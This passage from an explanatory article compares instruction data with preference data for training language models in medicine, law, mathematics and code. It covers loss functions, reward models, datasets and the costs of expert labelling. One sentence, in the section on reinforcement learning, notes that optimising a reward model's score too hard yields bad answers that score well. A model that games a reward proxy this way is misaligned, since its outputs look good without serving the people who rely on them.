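# Instruction data and preference data in specialised fields

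## Demonstrations, preference pairs and reward models

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

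That further training is called post-training, and it uses two kinds of data. *Instruction data* consists of prompts, each with one good answer for the model to imitate. A single prompt with its answer is a *demonstration*. *Preference data* consists of prompts, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. A single example is a *preference pair*, with a *chosen* and a *rejected* answer. At first people produced both kinds by hand, but models now produce much of each. Almost anyone can write or compare answers for everyday conversation. In medicine, law, mathematics and programming, both tasks usually require someone who knows the field, and one kind of data may be harder to get than the other.

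### One medical question, twice

MedQuAD is a collection of medical questions and answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) drew on it for a large set of biomedical training data. One MedQuAD question is "What are the genetic changes related to fragile X-associated tremor/ataxia syndrome?" The syndrome is an inherited disorder that causes tremor and poor coordination, often after the age of 50.

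As a demonstration, the item consists of the question and one answer, with no grade and nothing to compare the answer with. A suitable answer explains that the FMR1 gene, on the X chromosome, contains a stretch where the letters CGG repeat. Most people have 5 to 44 repeats, while people with the syndrome usually have about 55 to 200. The extra repeats raise the level of the gene's messenger RNA, which probably damages cells.

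The preference pair consists of that answer, labelled A, and an answer B from another model. B names the same gene and range of repeats, but it explains the damage slightly differently (the abnormal RNA may trap proteins that the cell needs) and also lists symptoms and related conditions. Zhang and colleagues built a web page that showed their expert reviewers both answers and let them vote for A, vote for B or skip. GPT-4 had already scored A at 5 and B at 4. If the reviewer also prefers A, it becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one.

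Reviewers were instructed to look for accuracy, usefulness and safety, and not to favour an answer for its length. Both answers in this pair give the same central fact, so reviewers have to choose between them on the details of mechanism and on how directly each one answers the question. They need some knowledge of genetics even to recognise that the central fact is the same.

### Training on demonstrations

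Developers use instruction data first, in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The SFT loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of the given answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model assigned probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it assigned 0.1 adds 2.30. Most of the loss therefore comes from tokens that the model assigned a low probability. In the fragile X demonstration, these might be "55" and "200", and the grammar around them would add very little.

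Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different data and, as Lambert describes, with the prompt's tokens left out of the sum so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. A model trained with SFT is called *instruction-tuned*, or *domain-tuned* if its data came from a single specialised field.

### Training on pairs

Preference data enters at the next stage, where it trains a *reward model*: a model that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The standard recipe starts from a theory of comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Setting $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores $r_i$ that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves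 a probability that depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The reward model supplies the scores, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

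Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 69%. If the judge did prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the judge preferred B, the same scores give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

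The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The training data show which of two answers to a question should score higher, but they don't set a score above which an answer is good.

The information in a set of pairs depends partly on whether it records the strength of each preference and how many questions it covers. Annotators often record how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert reports that developers mostly reduce these ratings to labels of chosen and rejected before training. A single prompt can also yield many pairs. Zhang and colleagues collected eight answers to each question, which makes 28 possible pairs, but these add much less information than pairs from 28 separate questions would.

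### Putting the reward model to work

The last stage is usually reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the *policy*, writes answers to a stock of prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score well. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

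The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising its score too hard produces bad answers that score well.

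The same scores can also be used without changing the policy, which saves the compute needed to train it. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on the preference pairs and need no separate reward model.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applied the full sequence in medicine, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a corpus of dialogues between patients and doctors. The paper is mainly about patient privacy, but its training pipeline is typical. It used 174,957 examples for SFT, 27,410 preference pairs for the reward model and 25,968 records for reinforcement learning. A doctor's reply could be used both as the answer to imitate in SFT and as the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from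 a general model instructed to reply like a non-expert.

### Two ways to build a reward model

The scores above come from a *discriminative* reward model. To make one, developers take a language model and replace the layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities with a small, untrained layer that outputs a single number. In the standard recipe, they then train this scoring layer on preference pairs. A domain-tuned model may contain a great deal of medical knowledge, but it still lacks a trained scoring layer.

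A *generative* reward model keeps the ability to generate text and outputs its judgment in that form. In the simple version that *GRAM* (2025) describes, the model reads the prompt with both answers and predicts a label, "A" or "B". The probability it assigns to "A" serves as a score between 0 and 1. Other versions generate written reasoning before the judgment. *GRAM-R²* (2025) points out that training a model to do this well can be expensive because annotators must write explanations as well as provide labels. Developers can instead prompt a general model to act as judge, which requires no preference data beyond any used to train that model.

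The better design seems to depend on the material. Lambert finds that generative models tend to score lower on the usual tests of reward models. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. They showed each pair to the generative models in both orders because these models can favour whichever answer comes first. Strong general models given only a judging prompt did best. Among models trained specifically as judges, neither the discriminative nor the generative kind clearly led. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of good legal preference data, but the ranking alone cannot establish this.

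### What each item teaches

A demonstration gives the model a whole answer to imitate, down to the wording. It doesn't mark which sentence mattered or show what a bad answer looks like. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss measures the probability of that particular text, so a correct paraphrase doesn't count. A preference pair also consists of whole answers, but one of them serves as a negative example. Lambert stresses that preference training also shows a model which kinds of response to avoid.

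The SFT loss does not discount poor demonstrations. In one of Bhujel's published test examples, a patient who has learned that she has breast cancer, and had felt no pain, asks whether to consult another doctor. The physician's reply lists the signs of breast cancer, does not address a second opinion, and ends by saying that the writer learned all this at special classes in the office. Had this record been in the training portion, SFT would have trained the model to imitate that reply as strongly as a good one. Bhujel's rule for making pairs would also have labelled it the chosen answer, because the rule depends on who wrote the reply. *Hippocrates* (2024) used similar material, but had GPT-4 compare a doctor's answer and two chatbot answers to each patient question, so its labels at least record a comparison.

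A preference pair records only which answer was judged better, and both may be wrong. If answer A had put the fragile X range at 300 repeats and answer B had placed the gene on the wrong chromosome, an annotator could still have picked one, and the loss would have had the same form. When three biomedical researchers reviewed 1,000 of the pairs that GPT-4 had labelled for Zhang and colleagues, they kept 777; the reasons for removal included disagreement among the reviewers, faulty questions and pairs in which both answers were incorrect. Lambert holds that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs of two wrong answers, which is plausible for tone or clarity but less reassuring for a question about a diagnosis or a dose. If all n answers are wrong, best-of-n with such a reward model picks the least bad one, and because the scores have no fixed zero, the winning score does not show whether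 the answer is correct.

Preference pairs also go out of date faster than instruction data. They work best when they are *on-policy*, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models make different kinds of mistakes. Lambert notes that instruction data does not have this restriction. A good explanation of the FMR1 gene remains usable for next year's model, while a preference between two answers from this year's models concerns text that next year's model might never write.

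### The puzzle

The usual argument for preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Lambert calls it "far easier", for both people and models, and offers this as a core intuition for why the method works. Someone who could never write a clear account of a genetic disorder may well recognise one. On this view, preference data should be cheaper to collect than demonstrations in every field.

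Work on specialised fields tends to start from the opposite premise, that demonstrations are easier to obtain than preference data. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) blend the weights of a domain-tuned model into a general reward model, on the grounds that "domain-specific SFT data is relatively more accessible compared to preference data". They cite no source for this claim, and they neither count datasets nor compare costs. They also note that preference labels in a specialised field require specialists, which is true, but demonstrations require them too. Their remark that many good domain-tuned models are free to download is more relevant, though it doesn't establish what the data behind those models cost. Zhang and colleagues likewise blame a scarcity of preference data for the slow progress of preference learning in biomedicine.

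Judging an answer should take a specialist less effort than writing one, yet written answers are supposedly what specialised fields have available. Either judging loses much of its advantage when the answers are technical, or the data a field has available depends on something other than the effort per item.

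## What specialised fields already have on record

Professionals write down answers as part of their ordinary work. Examiners publish answer keys, textbook writers print solutions, doctors reply to patients and programmers document their code. A developer who collects this material doesn't have to pay experts to write new answers. This would explain why a field can have more demonstrations than preference data even if its specialists find judging an answer easier than writing one. The explanation assumes that professions seldom record two answers to the same question along with a judgment of which is better, and that turning existing records into demonstrations costs little.

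### Answers written in the course of work

Medicine already has a lot of this material. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) drew on seventeen public medical datasets covering twenty tasks, including question answering, diagnosis and clinical note-taking. They count 1.2 million instructions, rounded up from about 1.15 million. About 925,000 of these come from real sources, and GPT-4 or ChatGPT produced the other 225,000. The team then used a model to generate 420,000 more, mainly from exam questions and medical paper abstracts.

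Courts also publish answers. The French Court of Cassation, which hears appeals on points of law, responds separately in its rulings to each ground of appeal, or distinct complaint against the lower court's decision. In *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to match 121,536 grounds with the court's reasons in 86,464 rulings from 2016 to 2025. Each match has the form of a demonstration, with the complaint as the prompt and the reasons as the answer.

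A large archive may not contain answers that developers want a model to imitate. Courts write for the parties and other courts, but someone seeking legal advice usually needs a different kind of text. *LexReward* (2026), a project on training legal models, took answers from five models, scored them against a rubric and used selected answers for SFT. It used no authentic judicial texts as training targets.

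Programmers and mathematicians answer one another's questions publicly on sites such as Stack Overflow and its mathematical counterpart in the Stack Exchange network. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used 97,646 questions from each of these two sites. The questions had an average of 3.8 answers on Stack Overflow and 3.2 on the mathematics site, or more than 300,000 answers from each, which suggests that these fields have competing answers on record as well as single ones.

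### From an exam item to a demonstration

Many professional records are too short to serve as demonstrations. In HeadQA, a dataset of Spanish healthcare specialist exams from 2013 to 2017, each entry has a question, several options and the correct choice, but no explanation. A model trained to imitate these records would learn to reply with only the letter of an option. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead converted all 6,600 questions into worked answers.

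They began with an English machine translation that bilingual speakers had checked. They then gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, each question with its options and correct answer, along with three worked examples. The prompt told the model to summarise the available information, analyse every option, explain the decision and finish with the chosen option in a fixed format. The model tried again until its final choice matched the correct answer.

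One exam-style item from the Aloe training data shows how much the model adds. The question describes a 45-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and asks which range of spinal nerves the injury has probably affected, given where certain sympathetic neurons emerge. The exam answer is just option C, "Thoracic 1 to lumbar 2". The model's demonstration explains what the sympathetic system does, locates the neurons in the thoracic and upper lumbar cord, and describes the effect of an injury there.

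Across the whole training set, the team also removed near-duplicates, used another model to flag questions that resembled test items, and discarded the lowest-scoring 10% on a combined measure of quality and complexity. It wrote 110 prompt templates so that the same task would appear in varied wording.

The check against the key catches a wrong final choice but not bad reasoning. Llama was given the correct answer before it wrote the explanation, so a match shows little more than that it followed instructions. If the key is wrong, the model writes a fluent defence of the wrong option. For UltraMedical, Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo answer each exam question, then compared its choice with the key. They discarded wrong answers and had the model retry those questions with similar solved examples. A match here is better evidence that the reasoning worked, although a guess among four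 options is right a quarter of the time.

Licences and privacy limit what developers can convert. Huang and colleagues warn that some exam material and legal texts carry restrictions on reuse. Using a model to rewrite the material can add more restrictions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of data that GPT-4 has annotated. Court judgments and letters to doctors often identify people, which exam questions rarely do, so someone has to remove the names before release.

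Even so, conversion is cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent about $20,000, mostly on GPT-4 Turbo calls, to produce 410,000 instructions and the accompanying preference labels. That is less than five cents per instruction, including the labels.

An exam key can produce both demonstrations and preference pairs at low cost, which weakens the contrast between them. Lambert points out that in mathematics a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. Huang and colleagues did something similar with legal questions that had reference answers, most of them from judicial exams. They sampled six responses to each question from two models, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This produced about 39,000 pairs, but training reward models on them brought limited and inconsistent gains.

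A developer can also start from a good answer and have a model write a worse one. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) describes more than 43,000 Chinese legal questions from real users, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. The model was prompted to write flawed answers with subtle faults, such as an incorrect statutory reference or a conclusion without legal support, and licensed legal professionals reviewed all the answers. But in the training portion, the sound answers are over a third longer on average, so a reward model could get many of these pairs right by picking the longer answer.

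### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Programming and mathematics are the clearest exceptions to the claim that professions seldom record comparisons. Question-and-answer sites keep several answers to a question, and readers vote on them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) turned these votes into 5.8 million training pairs. It scored each answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scored 4 and was preferred to an unaccepted answer with 3 upvotes, which scored 2.

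In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since collected "found" judgments of this kind across seven domains, without asking anyone to compare texts. They have about 100,000 answers with 316,000 votes from Mathematics Stack Exchange, but only 4,200 answers with 21,000 votes from the law site. The seven domains do not include medicine.

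Votes have several faults as preference labels. An early answer has more time to collect them, so a higher total may reflect timing. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Stanford Human Preferences, a set of 385,000 pairs from Reddit forums, including one on legal advice. To account for timing, the set counts an answer as better if it appeared later and still scored higher. *WorldPM* (2025) simply sampled two answers with different net votes from forums including Stack Exchange and Quora. Neither approach establishes whether the voters knew the subject.

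The votes are also sparse. In the *Axiomatic Preference Modeling* sample, mathematics answers had 5.1 upvotes on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2, so a few popular answers probably account for many of the upvotes. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes mistakenly scored model-written answers grounded in relevant evidence below irrelevant answers to related questions. This is probably because people who reply to a question usually stay on topic, so the training pairs contain few irrelevant answers.

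### Code review, appeals and second opinions

Software projects also record expert verdicts. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the program or don't. Spangher and colleagues include merge decisions on about 45,000 pull requests from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But maintainers normally judge one solution at a time, and two pull requests usually address different problems, so they don't form the kind of pair a reward model needs.

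Successive versions of the same code change are closer to preference data, because a reviewer may reject the first and accept the second. *A General Language Assistant* similarly made 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia's editing history by comparing pages before and after an edit that someone later reverted. In code review, though, the second version also responds to the reviewer's comments, which aren't in the original request.

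Appeals look more promising because a higher court rules on another court's answer to the same dispute. Matching the two judgments can be difficult, since China's official repository of judgments doesn't link first-instance decisions to appeals. *AppellateGen* (2026) started with 4,706,987 documents from that repository and ended with 7,351 matched cases. Many disputes never reach appeal, others end in mediation or withdrawal, and strict checks on case numbers and names removed more. *LegalWorld* (2026) found 75,309 matches in civil cases on the same site, so the yield depends heavily on the period covered and the rules for matching.

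Most of these matches may not contain a reversal. In the test set of *FAIR* (2023), which covers Chinese disputes over the employment status of older workers, the higher court reversed 98 of 416 judgments, or 24%. At that rate *AppellateGen* would contain about 1,700 reversals, but one type of dispute is a poor basis for an estimate. When the higher court upholds a judgment, it endorses the result but does not say that either text is the better answer.

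A reversal also has problems as a preference pair. The appeal court answers a somewhat different prompt, since it has read the first judgment and the arguments against it, and it may have new evidence. The later text is also always the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to prefer the style of appeal courts without learning to identify the legal error. The French rulings avoid the problem of matching documents, but they record whether a complaint succeeded, not which of two answers to it was better.

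Second medical opinions have similar limits. The second doctor often sees the patient later, perhaps with further test results, and the record may not show which opinion proved right. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to ask clinicians for their preferences. They searched 103,575 general chat prompts with paired model answers and found 7,034 about health. Three physicians then judged each pair independently.

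All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. Their overall kappa was 0.47, on a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when judges always agree. The original users' preferences matched the physicians' only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for picking between two answers at random. This is a serious problem for any plan to replace doctors' judgments with public votes.

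Clinicians sometimes compare answers when they try out models. *MedArena* (2026) collected their votes on pairs of model answers, so each record includes both texts and the choice of someone with relevant training. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, while lists made it somewhat less likely. Adjusting for such features changed the order of the leading models only slightly, so the votes seem to reflect more than formatting.

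### How long the data stay useful

Preference pairs work best on-policy, so stored pairs become less useful as models change. Lambert describes how this affects developers' schedules when they buy human preference data. A typical contract lasts six weeks, with a batch delivered each week. The buyer and supplier use the early batches to adjust the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from these batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

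The training and evaluation systems have to be ready before collection starts, because data that developers can't use quickly may go stale. Annotators in mathematics and programming are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead and often can't postpone the work. An inexperienced team may spend the final weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

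Human-written instruction data is less time-sensitive than preference data. Developers apply it directly to a pretrained model, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't depend on contrasting that model's good and bad answers. The difference matters most for existing data, since even a recent preference dataset contains answers from models that developers no longer use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* appeared in March 2025 with answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

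It is uncertain how much value old pairs lose. Lambert himself says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and developers still reuse older sets. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained their Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on 103,000 medical preferences from UltraMedical, whose answers came partly from earlier Llama and Qwen models. Lyu and colleagues took only the questions from UltraMedical's preference set, 16,872 of them, and used a model to create new grading criteria.

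Demonstrations can also go out of date when a change in the law or in treatment guidelines makes their answers wrong. Better models may also write better explanations. Lambert thinks models now write better training answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A developer returning to the Spanish exams today might keep the questions and answer keys, after checking them for outdated medicine, and regenerate every explanation.

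### The public stock in numbers

The table separates pairs judged by specialists from pairs labelled by models, by public votes or according to how the answers were made. It should also include two more sources. *ProMedical* (2026) provides about 50,000 medical preference samples from a pipeline that combines models with human involvement. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 940 legal pairs, which Huang and colleagues describe as labelled solely by model judges.

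| Field | Instruction data and written answers | Pairs judged by specialists | Other preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues: 1.62 million instructions, including 420,000 newly generated. Zhang and colleagues: 410,000 | Lyu and colleagues: 7,034, by three physicians each. Zhang and colleagues: 777, scored by GPT-4 and checked by biomedical experts | Zhang and colleagues: 1.8 million pairs from about 100,000 questions, scored by GPT-4. *ProMedical*: about 50,000, from models with human involvement |
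| Law | Floro and colleagues: 121,536 grounds with reasons. *From Query to Counsel*: over 43,000 answered questions | Huang and colleagues: 1,331, scored automatically and verified by annotators with legal expertise | *From Query to Counsel*: over 43,000, with deliberately flawed answers and review by lawyers. Huang and colleagues: about 39,000, scored by GPT-5.2. *Building Legal Reward Models*: 940, by model judges |
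| Mathematics | *Axiomatic Preference Modeling*: over 300,000 forum answers | Wang and colleagues: part of 4,918 pairs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, by annotators with relevant degrees | Spangher and colleagues: about 100,000 answers with 316,000 public votes |
| Code | *Axiomatic Preference Modeling*: over 300,000 forum answers | Wang and colleagues: 8,857, by annotators with software engineering experience | Spangher and colleagues: about 12,000 answers with 51,000 public votes |

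These figures can't be added together, because some of the data overlap (the Aloe data include material from UltraMedical, for example) and the forum answers are only samples. The forum figures for mathematics and code greatly understate the instruction data available. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 each contain over a million examples, largely synthetic, for training in reasoning and other skills.

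In medicine, specialists have judged few preference pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had about 130 instructions, excluding synthetic material, for every pair that physicians judged for Lyu and colleagues. Preference pairs overall are not scarce, however. UltraMedical contains more than four times as many pairs as instructions, although the pairs cover only about a quarter as many questions. The Chinese consultation data are harder to classify because lawyers reviewed the answers, but the instructions given to the model determined which answer was flawed.

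Once models write and score the answers, developers can largely choose how much instruction data and preference data to make. For one of its legal reasoning tasks, *LexReward* assigned 1,000 questions to SFT and 4,000 to preference training. The public figures also omit any data the largest AI developers have bought for their own use. Lambert reports that these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so their private collections may be quite different.

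## The price of new expert labels

Archives only help with questions that a profession has already answered. For other questions, a developer has to pay experts, and the relevant cost is that of one more demonstration or preference pair. The argument that judging is easier than writing should be strongest here, because an expert has to do one or the other from scratch.

### The case for comparing

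The argument was influential in robotics and video games before developers applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people could recognise when done well but could not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Few people could steer the robot's joints through a backflip, but contractors could watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. They read a task description of a sentence or two, then took three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

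In that setting, comparing was often the only practical option, so its price relative to demonstrating hardly mattered. Christiano and colleagues report that, in some tasks, people found it easier to compare clips than to give each one a numerical score.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" here can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. Demonstrations don't offer this, because the person giving them must already know roughly how to do the task well, and a system that imitates that person is unlikely to become much better than they are. This is a strong argument for preference data even if each label is expensive.

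Leike and colleagues also give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging whether "yes" is correct is no easier than answering the question. Many medical and legal exam questions are similar, since a judge without the answer key has to solve the question to know whether option C is right. Leike and colleagues argue that evaluation regains its advantage once the user also wants an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

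Early practice with language models fits the argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that helped make SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning the standard sequence. Its training data had 12,725 prompts for SFT and 33,207 for the reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each reward-model prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the developers had at least 199,000 pairs, more than fifteen for every demonstration.

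Ranking also reduces the reading needed for each comparison. A labeller who ranks nine answers reads the prompt once and each answer at least once, and the developer gets 36 pairs. Lambert was writing about this kind of general assistant work, and about later models, when he restated the case for comparing answers.

These counts show what OpenAI chose to collect, not what each item cost. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, that preference data cost much more than SFT data, and it repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference labels. That total doesn't show that each label was expensive, because a developer could spend as much by buying enough cheap ones.

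### What an expert has to do before choosing

Professional work usually takes much longer to assess than a two-second clip, which shows a contractor everything needed for a choice. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, and recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced each one, and had to justify their choices in detail.

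An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks. Assessing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. This is good evidence that judging skilled work is still faster than doing it, although it takes far longer than the few seconds Christiano's contractors needed.

The 27% is approximate, partly because experts reported their own completion times, which colleagues then checked, while software recorded the grading times. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean completion time of 9.5 hours, which would reduce the share to 19%. The 109 minutes covers only each expert's first grading of a task. Later comparisons on that task should be faster because the expert already knows the request and any reference files.

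Annotators need enough time to read or watch both items in full before they can compare them properly. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared edits made by AI systems with edits from a reference set, and they could answer only after both videos had played to the end at normal speed. Comparisons of written answers rarely have this safeguard, and an annotator paid per item has an incentive to skim.

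Checking an answer's facts can take longer than reading it. Suppose two answers give different maximum daily doses of a drug, and both are fluent and confident. A pharmacist who doesn't remember the dose has to look it up, which is most of the work of writing a short answer. If both doses turn out to be wrong, the pharmacist can record only which answer is less bad, despite now knowing the correct dose and being able to write it down in a minute. The comparison then costs almost as much as a demonstration, but the preference label leaves out the correct dose, which is the most useful thing the pharmacist learned.

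Other errors are much quicker to find. A mathematician may spot an invalid step near the start of a proof without knowing how to complete it, and a lawyer can see at once that an answer discusses the wrong country's law. Judging therefore has the largest advantage over writing when one answer has an obvious fault. This advantage will probably shrink as models improve and more comparisons are between two answers that look competent.

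### Paying for a second opinion

Experts often disagree, so a developer may want more than one expert to judge each pair. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The team also asked other experts to review cases in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had lost to a human professional. In 23% of their ratings, these reviewers thought the model's work was better.

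Medicine has more detailed evidence on where disagreement comes from. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, a large test of medical answers. Each judgment recorded whether an answer met one criterion, a narrower task than choosing between two whole answers. Most cases had two judges, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

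Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference either, though the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty and consider this a weak test.

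Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, since Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure an answer's quality, but a smaller effect remained when they left out the case in question. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer could therefore save some money by writing fuller prompts, but the saving would be limited because these prompt problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

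It is also difficult to predict which cases physicians will disagree on. A model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. Without a reliable way to predict disagreements, a developer who wants to catch them has to buy a second verdict on every item.

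The problem arises in translation as well as medicine. *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024) describes preference collection as slow and labour-intensive, with high demands on annotators and inconsistent standards among them.

### A simple cost model

Reading, checking, second opinions and discarded labels can go into one formula. Let $w$ be the expert's hourly wage, $t_{\text{read}}$ the hours needed to read both answers and $t_{\text{check}}$ the hours needed to check them. If $k$ experts judge each pair and the developer keeps a share $s$ of the resulting labels, one usable preference pair costs

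$$C_{\text{pair}} = \frac{w\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{check}})\,k}{s}$$

A demonstration by one expert costs $w\,t_{\text{write}}$, where $w$ is the expert's wage and $t_{\text{write}}$ is the time needed to write it. The table uses an invented example with a wage of $120 an hour, 30 minutes to write an answer and 15 minutes to compare two. Its last row also uses the 55.2% rate at which all three physicians agreed in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

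| Item | Expert time | Share kept | Cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, one writer | 30 minutes | All | $60 |
| Demonstration, with a 10-minute review by a second expert | 40 minutes | All | $80 |
| Preference pair, one judge | 15 minutes | All | $30 |
| Preference pair, two judges | 30 minutes | All | $60 |
| Preference pair, two judges | 30 minutes | 80% | $75 |
| Preference pair, three judges, majority decides | 45 minutes | All | $90 |
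| Preference pair, three judges, unanimous verdicts only | 45 minutes | 55.2% | $163 |

With a single judge, the pair costs half as much as the demonstration. Adding a second judge makes the costs equal, and discarding a fifth of the labels then makes the pair more expensive. That discard rate is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues' reviewers removed 22% of the biomedical pairs they checked.

A demonstration can also be wrong, so a careful developer would want someone to check it. In the example, a short review raises the price of a demonstration to $80, more than the $75 for a pair with two judges. Much of the extra cost of expert preferences comes from quality control, so a fair comparison has to apply similar standards to both kinds of data.

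If the same experts do both jobs, their wage cancels out. A pair is then cheaper than an unreviewed demonstration whenever

$$\frac{k}{s} < \frac{t_{\text{write}}}{t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{check}}}$$

The right-hand side is 2 in the invented example and about 3.7 for the professional tasks in *GDPval*. Patwardhan and colleagues had three people grade each piece of model work. If every label is usable, $k/s = 3$ and there is a modest saving. Discarding a fifth of the labels would raise $k/s$ to 3.75 and eliminate the saving.

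A developer can lower the price of each preference pair by asking experts to rank several answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Each expert then has to understand the question and look up the relevant facts only once. But the price per pair doesn't reflect that these extra pairs are less valuable, or that preference data goes out of date sooner than instruction data.

Experts don't have to write every demonstration from scratch, either. They can review a model's draft, accept it if it is good enough and do the task themselves if it isn't. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for this procedure as

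$$T = t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{review}} + (1 - q)\,t_{\text{write}}$$

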